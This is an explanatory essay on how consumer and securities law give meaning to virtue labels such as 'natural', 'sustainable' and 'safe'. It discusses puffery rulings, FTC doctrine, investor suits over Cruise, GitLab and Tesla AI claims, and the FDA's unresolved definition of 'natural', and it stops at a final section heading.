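# How "natural", "green", "ESG" and "safe AI" acquire legal meaning

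## What makes a word like "natural" or "safe" hard to enforce?

Virtue labels are words of praise, such as "natural", "green", "responsible" and "safe", that companies use to sell things. There is no agreed test for when these labels are true, but consumer law in many countries forbids sellers to mislead buyers, so regulators and courts have to rule on them. Regulators and courts have done so for food, environmental advertising and investment funds, and are now starting to do so for artificial intelligence.

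A shopper can use a kitchen scale to check whether a box of cereal contains the 500 grams it claims, but she has no comparable test for the word "natural" on the same box. The maker could mean that the oats grew without synthetic pesticides, that the recipe has no artificial colouring, or only that the factory did little to the grain. An oil company with an exemplary board might belong in an "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) fund, or it might be what she bought the fund to avoid. If a chatbot advertised as "safe" refuses to explain how to make a poison but gives a distressed teenager bad advice, she cannot tell whether the claim is untrue.

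A consumer who reads "natural" on a label cannot check the claim, and nobody has agreed on what the word means. Even a claim with a definite meaning, such as "grown without synthetic pesticides", can be one she has no way to verify herself.

### Claims the buyer cannot check

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. People inspect search goods, such as clothes, before buying them, and judge experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality remains in doubt after the purchase. In the standard case of repairs, the customer has paid the bill and still worries that the expert skipped the work or did unnecessary work (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).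 Most virtue labels are likewise credence claims, which the buyer cannot check before or after buying.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality can stop trade, using used cars as the example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should change hands. But buyers can judge only the average quality of the cars on offer. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or less. Those cars average 0.5, so a typical one is worth 0.75 to a buyer, and no buyer will pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw and the average falls again. At every price, the average quality on offer is half the price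 and buyers value that average at three quarters of the price, so no cars sell. With full information, trade could have produced a gain of up to half a unit per car.

The total collapse of the market in Akerlof's model depends on the numbers assumed, and he said he chose cars because they were easy to understand rather than realistic. For labels, the milder version of the problem is what matters. A farmer who pays more to grow oats without pesticides has to compete with one who only prints "natural" on the sack. If shoppers can't tell the oats apart, both sell at the same price, and the careful farmer gives up or stops being careful. Akerlof counted this loss of honest business as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

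He also listed institutions that counteract this problem: guarantees, brand names and licensing. A brand name works partly because a disappointed customer can stop buying. That remedy mostly fails for a credence claim, because the customer never finds out that she should be disappointed. A car owner learns within months whether the car is a lemon, but someone can eat the cereal for ten years without learning anything about the pesticides, so somebody other than the buyer has to check.

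Buyers do not always gain when checking gets cheaper. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, models an expert who sets prices and recommends a treatment to a consumer, who can then pay to verify the advice. The consumer gets no net benefit when verification is prohibitively expensive, because she wastefully rejects advice, or when it is free, because the expert captures the whole gain through the price. She does better at costs in between. Kim's result concerns expert advice, so it applies only loosely to a word on a product label.

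### Words that describe and praise at once

If everyone agreed on what to look for, checking would take only money and laboratories. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) explains why people will never agree on how to use some words. People who argue over whether a picture "is painted in oils" agree on what the phrase means and disagree only about the paint, but when they argue over whether it is "a work of art", they disagree about how to use the phrase itself.

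Gallie called a concept essentially contested when it meets five conditions. First, it credits someone with a valued achievement. Second, that achievement has several parts. Third, people can sensibly rank those parts differently. Fourth, what counts as the achievement can change unpredictably with circumstances. Fifth, each party knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. His example was an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no referees. One team bowls for speed, while others care more about direction, swerve or spin, and every team's supporters call their own side "the champions".

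"Sustainable" fits Gallie's conditions rather well, although he had art, democracy and the Christian tradition in mind. The word praises what it describes, and it covers carbon, water, wages and much else, which two honest fund managers can weight differently. "Safe" fits too, because one chatbot developer may care most about refusing dangerous requests and another about privacy, and new uses bring harms that neither had thought of.

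Gallie also considered the objection that people arguing over a contested concept may only be confused, using one word for two different things, and would stop once somebody separated the meanings. He answered that they are arguing about the same concept if all sides trace their use back to a shared exemplar, such as a past team whose play everyone admires. It is hard to name such an exemplar for "natural" cereal. "No synthetic pesticides" and "little processing" seem to be two different achievements under one word, and a regulator could require sellers to say which they mean. That works less well for "safe" or "sustainable", where buyers probably want an overall judgment, so whoever defines those words has to take a side on how much each factor counts.

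In 1938, the philosopher Charles Stevenson described how a speaker can take a side without appearing to, by using a persuasive definition that gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps its praise. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an encyclopedia entry from a French language-research laboratory, retells his example. One person says that a mutual friend lacks culture, meaning education and literary references. The other replies that the friend has imagination and originality, and so has deeper culture than many educated people. The new definition applies the word's praise to the friend. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, finds the same move in advertising copy and quotes Aldous Huxley's joke about the brewers' trade papers, where "true temperance" includes a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner. A fund company that defines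 "sustainable" as "holds no tobacco shares" does much the same thing.

Such definitions are not always tricks. The ICAR entry points out that the first speaker also relies on a definition of culture, but an older one. Aberdein considers a redefinition legitimate if the speaker makes the theory behind it plain and gives a reason for attaching the new sense to the old word instead of inventing a new word. A year before he wrote about persuasive definitions, Stevenson proposed another test in *Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*. People who accept a definition must afterwards be able to say everything they wanted to say with the old word. Defining "sustainable" as "holds no tobacco shares" fails this test, because a saver who worries about oil still needs the word to express that concern. An official definition can fail in the same way if the word on the packet still conveys praise but officials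 have defined it by whatever they were able to measure.

### The law's basic tools

In the United States, much of this work falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices advertising. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to show that anyone was misled, and it presumes that claims about health and safety are material.

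The reasonable consumer is the hypothetical ordinary buyer whose understanding determines what a claim means. Foolish misreadings don't count, so a baker isn't liable to the few people who may believe that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. But when reasonable buyers take a claim in more than one way and one of those meanings is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This rule is hard on virtue labels like "natural", which has several reasonable readings, and most cereals will fail at least one of them. However, the FTC generally leaves alone puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. The vagueness that exposes a seller to several false readings therefore also lets the seller argue that the word had no definite meaning.

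The agency is also slower to act when people buy a cheap product often and can easily evaluate it, because a seller who wants repeat customers then has little reason to lie. Cereal is cheap and people buy it every week, but they cannot easily tell whether it is "natural", so this reason for holding back does not apply.

Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have before making an objective factual claim. Under the FTC (1984) policy, this evidence must provide a reasonable basis for the claim. Evidence gathered after the advertisement runs does not cure a violation, though the agency may decide not to sue if the claim turns out to be true. How much evidence is enough depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field think is reasonable. A firm that writes "tests prove"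 must have the tests. The FTC applies the same deception and substantiation principles to food advertising.

Requiring substantiation suits credence claims because it moves the burden from buyers, who cannot check the claim, to sellers, who often can. But the requirement applies only to objective claims, so officials have to decide what "safe" asserts about a chatbot before they can ask for evidence.

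In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires when applying it to something already done. "No cereal with an ingredient on this list may carry the word 'natural'" is a rule, and "do not mislead" is a standard. Rules typically take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply, because every firm has to guess what they require and every judge has to work it out again. When firms can easily find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to follow it. The drawback is that a rule can prohibit harmless cases and miss harmful ones, and for a contested word it also imposes one party's weighting of the criteria on everybody.

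### Five responses and four tests

Faced with a virtue label that nobody has defined, a legal system can respond in five ways.

- Ignore it as puffery: a court dismisses a complaint about "the world's friendliest cereal". (The FTC refused this defence to a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle".)
- Judge it case by case: an agency asks what buyers of one "natural" shampoo understood by the word, and what evidence the maker had.
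- Set a threshold: a fund may call itself "sustainable" once 80% of its investments meet stated criteria.
- Ban the unqualified word: since 27 September 2026, as Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, reports, the European Union has applied new rules against greenwashing, under which a seller cannot call a product "eco-friendly" and leave it at that.
- Require certification: the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), the law behind that ban, also forbids sustainability labels that have no certification scheme or public authority behind them.

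These approaches are less separate in practice. A seller in the EU can avoid the ban by explaining the claim alongside it, but the law firm Bird & Bird, in its note *Directive to empower consumers for the green transition*, expects that courts will need several decisions to settle how much explanation is enough. Applying the ban therefore still requires some case-by-case judgment. Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, reports that companies still have no clear way to prove that a green claim is true. Certification is also only as reliable as the checking behind it, and almost half of the 230 ecolabels available in the EU have very weak verification or none, according to *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups.

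A response that looks strict can therefore end in box-ticking (also called symbolic compliance by scholars), where firms meet the wording of a requirement without serving its purpose. Four tests help distinguish box-ticking from a meaningful standard: whether conduct changed, whether the rule measures what buyers take the word to mean, whether outsiders can check it, and whether it is hard to game.

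Suppose a government lets washing powder brands use the word "river-friendly" if one wash releases no more than 0.5 grams of phosphate, which feeds algae. Before the rule, 25 of the 100 brands on sale met that limit. A year later, 40 meet it, and all 40 print the word.

Of the 15 brands that appear to have changed their conduct, six changed the recipe and nine changed only the instructions. The nine brands' powder contains 0.8 grams of phosphate per 100 grams, and the box used to recommend 100 grams per wash. It now recommends 50, which lowers the official figure to 0.4 grams per wash, but customers still use the old scoop. As a result, 34 of the 40 "river-friendly" boxes hold the same powder as before. The rule fails to prevent gaming, so it does little to change conduct.

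Suppose phosphate causes 30% of the harm a wash does to a river, and other ingredients cause the rest. A brand that halves its phosphate would reduce the total harm by 15%, so a buyer who thought "river-friendly" meant harmless would still be doing 85% of the old damage.

The rule does best on outside checking. Anyone can buy a box and pay a laboratory to measure the phosphate, without asking the maker. (If the limit applied to a factory's yearly average, only the maker would have the figures.)

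The trick with the instructions is easy to stop by setting the limit per 100 grams of powder instead of per wash. The gap in meaning is harder to close, because a rule that covered the other 70% of the harm would need tests for many more ingredients, and perhaps for how each behaves in a particular river. Fewer outsiders could afford to repeat those tests, so the label would be closer to what buyers mean but harder to check.

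## When is a claim of virtue too vague to be false?

A rule can define a virtue label in advance, for example by setting a phosphate limit for products sold as "river-friendly". Most virtue labels have no such rule, so a US seller accused of lying can argue that its label is puffery, a claim too vague to be false. Companies use this defence against customers who sue over advertising and shareholders who sue after the share price falls.

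In *Ricardo Moncada v. Nuna Baby Essentials, Inc*, a New York federal ruling about a child's car seat, Castel (2026) describes two kinds of puffery. One is a subjective opinion that nobody can prove false. The other is bluster that a reasonable consumer would recognise as exaggeration, such as "the best coffee in the universe". Virtue labels are hardly ever bluster, because shoppers take a word like "responsible" on a packet seriously. A company that calls the word puffery therefore has to argue that nothing could prove it false.

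### Why the law ignores vague praise

The argument for the defence has three premises:

1. Nobody can test a vague claim.
2. No reasonable person relies on a claim that nobody can test.
3. A claim that no reasonable person relies on cannot mislead anyone the law protects.

Vague praise would be harmless if all three were true, but companies pay to put it in front of buyers, which suggests that it influences them.

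The first premise is flawed because a word with no sharp boundary can still have clear cases. "Tall" has no exact threshold, yet a man of 150 centimetres is not tall. Likewise, a car seat whose harness comes loose is not safe, wherever the line between safe and unsafe falls. Companies can also test an advertisement on a sample of buyers before running it to learn what they take a word to mean, and a court can consider the same sort of survey. The premise is more plausible for a word like "natural", where a survey may show only that buyers disagree.

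Advertising budgets are the most direct evidence against the second premise. A company that prints "safe" on every box expects to sell more boxes or charge more for each. If every reasonable buyer ignored the word, a competitor could drop it and save the money. This is decent evidence but not proof, because an advertisement can make a brand familiar without anybody believing the adjectives, and some firms may advertise mainly because their rivals do. The buyers who respond could also be the few credulous ones whom the reasonable consumer test excludes.

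A difference in price would be better evidence, and New York law already lets a buyer sue over one. Her injury is the "price premium", the extra amount she paid because of a misleading statement. Castel allowed such a claim over a seat that sells for $450 to $550, but only on the basis of the maker's factual statements. He treated phrases such as "premium baby gear" and "unwavering security" as puffery, without asking whether they had also raised the price.

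The second premise also depends on what the buyer can find out for herself. Judge Learned Hand gave what is still the best-known defence of the rule in a 1918 dispute over the sale of a vacuum cleaner business. He said that buyers and sellers both know that sales talk is not to be believed. But that buyer had been free to examine and try the machine, and Hand said that a seller has no excuse for a false opinion when the buyer has good reason to rely on it. Buyers cannot check most virtue labels this way, so they have little to rely on except the seller.

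On the third premise, a seller who argues that "safe" influenced nobody must overcome the FTC's presumption that safety claims are material. The seller can still argue that the word asserted nothing in particular, but that repeats the first premise. Rules on green advertising, by contrast, treat an unqualified "eco-friendly" as a broad promise.

### Opinions and general assurances

Companies often put "we believe" in front of a virtue claim. The US Supreme Court decided in 2015 how much protection those words give, in a case about Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes. Omnicare had told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued.

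The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still break the law if the speaker does not actually hold it, or if it contains a false fact. The Court gave the example of a television maker who says he believes his sets have the sharpest picture because they use a patented technology that his competitors lack. If no such technology exists, the statement can break the law even though he presented it as a belief. The Court also said that an opinion can mislead by leaving out how the speaker arrived at it. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects the company to have consulted a lawyer. If it did not, the statement misleads her even if the company sincerely believed it.

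A mine owner who says "we believe our mine is safe" without having read the inspection reports could be liable under *Omnicare*. But this is hard to show, because investors have to set out specific facts about what the company knew or failed to look into, usually before they can demand its internal documents.

The shareholder case against the investment bank Goldman Sachs raised a different problem with general assurances. The bank had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for dealing with conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, accused the bank of selling clients a mortgage investment without telling them that a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose its contents. The share price fell by about 13% that day. The shareholders argued that the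 assurances had kept the price from falling earlier, not that they had pushed it up.

Shareholders who sue as a group normally rely on a presumption that the market price reflects whatever a company says in public, so none of them has to prove that she read the statement at issue. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price. In 2021 the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the price. The Court reasoned that a fall in the price after specific bad news is weaker evidence that an earlier statement affected the price if that statement was much more general than the news.

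The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, applied this in 2023 and decertified the class, so the shareholders could no longer sue as a group. It found too wide a gap between the bank's broad assurances and the SEC's detailed accusations. The bank had also shown that its share price barely moved on more than thirty earlier dates when the press reported on its conflicts of interest.

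Looking at share prices is a better way to decide whether anyone relied on vague words than presuming that nobody did. But bad news is nearly always specific, so it will seldom match a generic assurance. If Goldman had told investors that a committee reviewed every mortgage deal for conflicts before the sale, that statement would have been much closer to what the shareholders accused it of.

### When "safe" becomes a fact

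Courts sometimes reject the puffery defence for safety claims. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders of its owner, Massey Energy, alleged that the company had presented itself as a leader in safety and had published accident rates that understated its injuries. Massey called its statements puffery, but a federal judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. Outsiders could check Massey's accident rate against injury records, and safety matters a great deal to anyone valuing a coal mine because regulators can close a dangerous one.

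Parents care about the safety of a car seat at least as much, but two federal judges in New York reached opposite results on it within three weeks in spring 2026.

The first ruling, from 30 March, concerned Nuna's Rava car seat. Crumbs and dust could get into the harness adjuster and let the harness work loose. The US road safety regulator received 129 complaints about the seat, 125 of which mentioned a loose harness. Nuna recalled more than 600,000 seats, but it sent owners a cleaning kit and replacement parts instead of taking the seats back. A mother who had paid $399.99 sued, and Nuna argued that its advertising was puffery.

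Judge Castel treated "reliable anchor" as opinion, but found that "exceeds American safety standards" and Nuna's description of extensive testing at independent laboratories could be statements of fact. Nuna objected that it had named no particular standard, and cited an earlier case in which a judge excused a seller who promised pearls that met "the strictest standards". Castel answered that a parent could reasonably think Nuna meant tests that went beyond what the law requires.

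On 17 April the second judge dismissed a suit over a child car seat from Columbus Trading Partners, which had advertised a "higher standard of safety" and German engineering. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet describes the decision in *"Higher standard of safety" is puffery even as to child car seats* (2026). The pins that anchored the harness tended to break, and the company had told parents to check them before every use. The judge agreed that a seat that needs such checks is defective by definition. He still found the advertising too vague to be false, partly because a "standard" describes a plan or policy, not the resulting product. He noted that judges had already disagreed over whether Uber's claims to offer "the safest rides on the road" were verifiable or merely boastful.

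"Exceeds American safety standards" and "a higher standard of safety" probably give a parent in a shop much the same impression. They differ legally because American standards exist and can be looked up, so Nuna's claim to exceed them can be tested. But those standards may not cover what parents mean by safety. A seat could do better than the law requires in every crash test and still have a harness that fails after biscuit crumbs build up in it for a few months. Nuna's statement would then be true, and the mother could lose at trial even though she would never call the seat safe.

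When a claim is too vague to be false, buyers can sue over what the company left out, but this doesn't reliably work. Castel rejected a claim that Nuna had hidden the problem, because any buyer could have found the complaints on public websites. In another car seat case, a federal judge in California allowed the omission claims but dismissed the false advertising claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses False Advertising Claims In Car Seat Suit, Allows Omission Claims* (2026).

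The word "safe" can also become easier to disprove when a seller explains it. In *Deadly automatic litterbox might be falsely advertised as "safe"* (2026), Tushnet writes that the word is general enough to be puffery, but that courts sometimes treat it as falsifiable because safety matters so much. The litter box killed a cat. Its maker had called it "safe" and had also advertised that it always stayed partly open and could not trap a pet, a claim about the design that anyone can check.

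### Three investor cases

Shareholders find it harder to sue than shoppers do. Under a 1995 law, they must explain why each statement was false and give facts that strongly suggest the speaker lied or was reckless, a state of mind called scienter. Three rulings from 2025 applied these rules to claims about artificial intelligence and self-driving cars. In all three, the judges were deciding whether the case could continue, so they took the shareholders' factual allegations as true.

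**General Motors and Cruise.** Executives at General Motors (GM) and Cruise, its majority-owned robotaxi company, had called Cruise's cars "fully driverless", "Level 4" and safer than a human driver. Kumar (2025), in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, treated the three claims differently, for reasons other than puffery.

The shareholders took "fully driverless" to mean that the cars drove without human help. They alleged that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Judge Kumar found the phrase true in the sense investors would have understood, which was only that nobody sat behind the wheel, because the companies had explained it that way and disclosed that they used remote operators. One executive had gone further and said that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop". Kumar accepted that this could be false, but she dismissed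 the claim because the shareholders had too little evidence that he knew it was false.

"Level 4" comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation. A Level 4 system must do all of the driving within the conditions it was designed for, and when it cannot continue, it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. According to the shareholders, remote workers steered Cruise's cars through manoeuvres such as U-turns 2 to 4% of the time, and the cars often stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles. Cruise replied that stopping was what the definition required. Kumar held that the allegations, if true, conflicted with both requirements, and that whether each stop was proper was a question of fact for later. She let the claim proceed against Cruise, its chief executive Kyle Vogt and its chief operating officer, but dismissed it against the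 GM executives, who had used the same term, because nothing showed that they knew about the failures.

The shareholders' challenge to the claim that Cruise's cars were "safer than a human driver" failed because they had no figure for how often human drivers hit children. They had calculated that if everyone drove like Cruise's cars, drivers would hit children more than 27 times a day, but that number alone could not show which was safer. A comparative claim that is testable in principle can still survive a lawsuit because its critics don't have data for both sides of the comparison.

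Lawyers at Cooley have published two explanations of the "Level 4" ruling. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) says the claim survived because the court found the technical criteria hard to assess so early in the case. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), published five months later, says it survived because the term's technical definition gave the court a benchmark. The ruling supports the second explanation. Kumar quoted the engineers' definitions at length, checked the allegations against them, and never suggested that they were too hard for her to assess. The later article does, however, wrongly attribute to Cruise the shareholders' argument that "Level 4" and "fully driverless" meant the same thing.

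The case also covered a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's executives knew this within hours, but the company gave reporters a video that ended before the dragging and talking points saying the car had stopped immediately after the impact. It gave some regulators the full account but withheld the complete video from others.

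Cruise did not dispute that its public account was misleading, so Pao and colleagues overstate the role of its reports to regulators when they say that the court used them as a benchmark and that the mismatch supported both falsity and scienter. Kumar considered Cruise's dealings with regulators when she weighed intent. Cruise said it had only been concentrating on its investigation and on talking to regulators, but she saw no legitimate reason for it to keep spreading the incomplete account or to hide the dragging from some of those regulators. The regulatory record was also unreliable, because an administrative ruling had found that Cruise misled California's motor vehicle department. Comparing public statements with reports to regulators is still useful when a company speaks vaguely in public, because the details it gives officials can show what it knew.

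GM later left the case. The remaining claims against it concerned statements that Cruise could start earning money without further research. In February 2026, Kumar accepted that GM and its executives had not made those statements (Bloomberg Law, *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis*, 2026).

GitLab sells software that programmers use to write, test and release code. In 2023 it raised the monthly price of its main subscription from $19 to $29 per user while promoting new AI features. Its shares fell by about 21% in a day in March 2024 after a disappointing forecast, and shareholders accused it of overstating both the features and the demand for them. In *Dolly v. GitLab Inc* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case but allowed the shareholders to try again.

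The judge in the GitLab case classed as puffery several statements that began with "we believe", "I think" or "we feel", including "We feel good about our ability to compete". She reasoned that investors do not rely on feelings that nobody can measure. Pao and colleagues conclude from the ruling that such phrases are an effective defence. They did help, but GitLab also won on several other grounds. A 1995 law protects predictions that come with meaningful warnings, and GitLab had given warnings. The judge also found too little evidence of intent.

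The challenge to GitLab's most specific claims also failed. The company had said that customers could already use 14 AI features, and that some reported efficiency gains of more than 50%. The judge did not dismiss these claims as too vague, but the shareholders couldn't show that they were untrue. One former employee, asked whether the AI products matched what the company said in public, said they were "not there yet" but did not name a feature that fell short. By January 2026 the investor in the case had agreed to drop it, according to Bloomberg Law's *GitLab Shareholder Drops Suit Against Executives Over AI Demand* (2026).

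Tesla's shareholders sued over statements the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, made about self-driving technology between 2019 and 2023. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), which does not bind later courts. Regulators and drivers have separately challenged the name "Autopilot".

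In the shareholders' case against Tesla, much depended on exact wording. Tesla had said that its system needed "a fully attentive driver", so the judges took Musk's safety claims to mean that a person driving with the system was safer than one driving without it, not that the car was safer on its own. They read "capable of zero intervention drives" just as narrowly, since Musk had admitted that he still had to intervene. At least four of his eight predictions about when full autonomy would arrive were opinions under *Omnicare*, and the shareholders had not shown that he disbelieved them. Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology was complex and might be late also made it harder to infer that anyone had meant to deceive.

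The judges read each statement together with its qualifications, as a careful investor might. Someone who heard only "zero intervention drives" could easily have formed a different impression of the car.

### The advantage of the vaguer claim

These rulings give companies some reason to prefer vaguer phrases. The lawsuit over "a higher standard of safety" failed, but it would probably have survived if the phrase had been "exceeds American safety standards". Using "Level 4" exposed Cruise to legal risk, while using "driverless" did not. Pao and colleagues advise companies that in public statements "the safer course is to use plain, nontechnical language", since courts are less likely to measure it against a definition. They also recommend documenting the factual basis for every AI claim before making it. In an earlier article, their firm predicted that descriptions would become less precise,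 which it called unfortunate. The two articles are evidence of what lawyers recommend, but neither measures whether companies have followed the advice.

Honest firms can also have a reason to be vague. Suppose a car seat maker would earn an extra $7 million from the slogan "built for safety", and $10 million from "no harness failures in 10,000 tests", because parents like detail. The second claim is true, but there is a one in ten chance that somebody sues over it and gets past the first stage, which would cost the maker $40 million in legal fees and settlement. The expected cost is $4 million, so the specific claim is worth $6 million, $1 million less than the slogan, and the maker leaves its test results out of the advertisement. If judges threw out more of the suits against true claims, and the chance fell to one in twenty, the specific claim would be worth $8 million and the maker would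 use it. GitLab's 14 features are an encouraging example, since the judge dismissed the complaint about them without a trial.

Defenders of the puffery rule can reply that vague claims also carry less information. Buyers should discount them, and a firm with something good to report will want to say so, which leads buyers to suspect that its vaguer rivals have nothing good to report. This does happen in some markets. In the pearl case that Nuna relied on, a competitor had specified that its pearls met the standards of the Gemological Institute of America, which grades gems. A customer who cared about grading could see the difference between that claim and "the strictest standards" and buy from the competitor.

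The reply fails when buyers don't notice that anything is missing. A parent comparing two car seats has no reason to suspect that a court would treat one slogan as a factual claim and the other as no claim at all. If she finds them equally reassuring, the vague one sells just as well and carries less legal risk. Tushnet makes a similar complaint in her note on the "higher standard of safety" ruling, with a sarcastic remark about requiring consumers to read like lawyers.

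Detail may not help an investor much if she cannot judge it. "Level 4" was the most precise thing Cruise said about its cars, but it was informative only to investors who knew what the engineers' scale required. Once Cruise had used the term, the court could apply the scale's fixed meaning. But Cruise did not have to use it, and a competitor could avoid the test by calling its cars "driverless" instead.

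## Why did "organic" food get a legal definition while "natural" did not?

In 1990 the US Congress passed two laws about food labels. One required the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write a national standard for "organic". The other required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees the labels of most foods other than meat and poultry, to define several nutrition terms such as "light". As *The Natural Aversion* (2012) notes, Congress did not include "natural" among the terms the FDA had to define. A trader who sells ordinary corn as organic can now go to prison, but the FDA still has no binding definition of "natural".

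The main reason seems to be that organic farmers wanted a national definition and were willing to pay for somebody to enforce it, while food companies had little reason to want one for "natural", at least until their customers began suing them. The vagueness of "natural" is also part of the explanation, but the USDA managed to define the word for meat, and people fought over the meaning of "organic" too.

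### The FDA's informal policy

The FTC was the first agency to try to define "natural" food. In the mid-1970s it wanted to limit the term to foods with no artificial ingredients and only minimal processing, but it gave up in 1983 because the restriction was too unwieldy to track, according to Fortune (2015).

The USDA, which regulates meat and poultry, wrote a similar test in November 1982 and kept it. Its memorandum, reproduced in the Natural Products Association's *Notification of Request for Comments*, requires a producer to show that the product contains no artificial flavouring, colouring, chemical preservative or other synthetic ingredient, and that neither the product nor its ingredients are more than minimally processed. Grinding or freezing beef is acceptable. The department can enforce the test because producers need its approval for the label. But the test doesn't cover farming,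 so chicken raised in a crowded shed can still be labelled "natural".

The FDA does not approve food labels in advance. In 1991 it published an informal policy that "natural" means a food contains nothing artificial or synthetic, including any colouring, that people would not normally expect in it. Negowetti (2014) explains in *Food Labeling Litigation* that this policy has only the weight of an advisory opinion.

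The policy is hard to apply because it depends partly on what people normally expect to find in a food. A dairy that uses beetroot juice to make strawberry yogurt pinker cannot call the yogurt natural, even though the juice comes from a plant, because the policy excludes added colour from any source. But if nearly every bakery adds the same preservative to its bread, a baker can argue that buyers expect it, so an additive becomes easier to defend as natural as its use spreads.

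The policy also leaves out much of what a shopper might care about. According to the FDA's page *Use of the Term Natural on Food Labeling*, the agency did not intend the policy to cover pesticides, did not explicitly address processing methods such as pasteurisation and irradiation, and did not consider whether "natural" should describe a health benefit.

In 1993 the FDA considered replacing the policy with a formal rule. Some commenters wanted to ban the word, while others wanted companies to use it freely. The agency dropped the idea, deciding that none of the comments gave it a specific direction to follow and that it had other priorities and too few resources. It has dealt with the word case by case ever since, mostly through warning letters. In 2011, for example, it objected to Alexia Foods calling a potato and mushroom dish natural when it contained a synthetic preservative.

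A warning letter carries no fine, and there are many labels. In 2010 Michael Taylor, then the FDA's deputy commissioner for foods, compared the job to playing "Whac-a-Mole, with one hand tied behind your back". He complained that proving a claim misleading was costly and that marketing staff could think of a new one the next day.

### Should a judge wait for the agency?

Customers and their lawyers took over some of this work. They cannot sue under the federal food and advertising laws, so they use state laws against deceptive selling. Federal consumer class actions over food labels rose from 19 in 2008 to more than 102 in 2012, according to a study that Negowetti cites. She counts more than 150 food labelling class actions since 2011, at least 100 of them about "natural". Lawyers nicknamed the federal court for the San Francisco area the "Food Court" because so many of the cases went there.

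Such suits are still common. The law firm Perkins Coie's annual review, *Food & Consumer Packaged Goods Litigation*, counts 296 food and beverage class actions nationwide in 2024 and 221 in 2025. Those totals include disputes about serving sizes, protein and much else, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures.

Food companies often asked judges to pause these cases until the FDA had stated its position. Under the doctrine of primary jurisdiction, a court can leave an issue to an agency when it needs the agency's expertise and a uniform answer. In 2010 several federal courts granted six-month pauses in suits about drinks containing high-fructose corn syrup, as Nutritional Outlook reports, in the hope that the FDA would define "natural", but the FDA declined.

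Judges turned to the FDA again in 2013, over genetically modified crops. Buyers had sued Gruma, which makes tortilla products, and the judge found "a gaping hole" in the rules. She did not want to usurp the FDA's authority, so she asked it whether food made from genetically modified seed could be labeled "natural", "all natural" or "100% natural". Two other federal judges also put cases on hold while they waited for an answer.

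The FDA answered all three in January 2014 and "respectfully" declined to decide, as Arnold & Porter's *The Food Fight Continues* (2014) recounts. It wrote that it would change its policy only through a public process, not in the middle of a private lawsuit. A definition would also require it to work with the USDA and to consider fertilisers, animal husbandry, nanotechnology and many other farming and factory methods. According to Negowetti, the FDA also cited consumer beliefs, free speech law and, again, a lack of resources.

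In November 2015 the FDA invited public comments on whether and how to define "natural", because it had received three petitions asking it to define the word and one asking it to prohibit it. The comment period closed on 10 May 2016. More than ten years later the agency has not proposed a definition, and its informal policy from the early 1990s remains in place.

The judges who waited and the judges who didn't were partly answering different questions. A judge can decide what a reasonable buyer understood without help from food scientists. A federal judge in California made this point in 2009, in a passage that later rulings quote: "every day courts decide whether conduct is misleading." But whether genetically modified corn is natural is closer to a policy choice, and if each court makes it separately, the same tortilla chips could be lawful in one state and deceptive in another.

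Waiting for the FDA makes sense only if the agency intends to answer. By 2017 it had declined twice, but some courts were still prepared to wait. That June, judges paused at least two lawsuits over weedkiller in oats, according to *Minnesota Federal Judge Says Glyphosate Claims are "Unreasonable"* by Kelley Drye, a law firm that was handling one of the cases. A pause favors the company, which can keep printing the word "natural" while the case is on hold.

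### Granola bars, sunscreen and the word "all"

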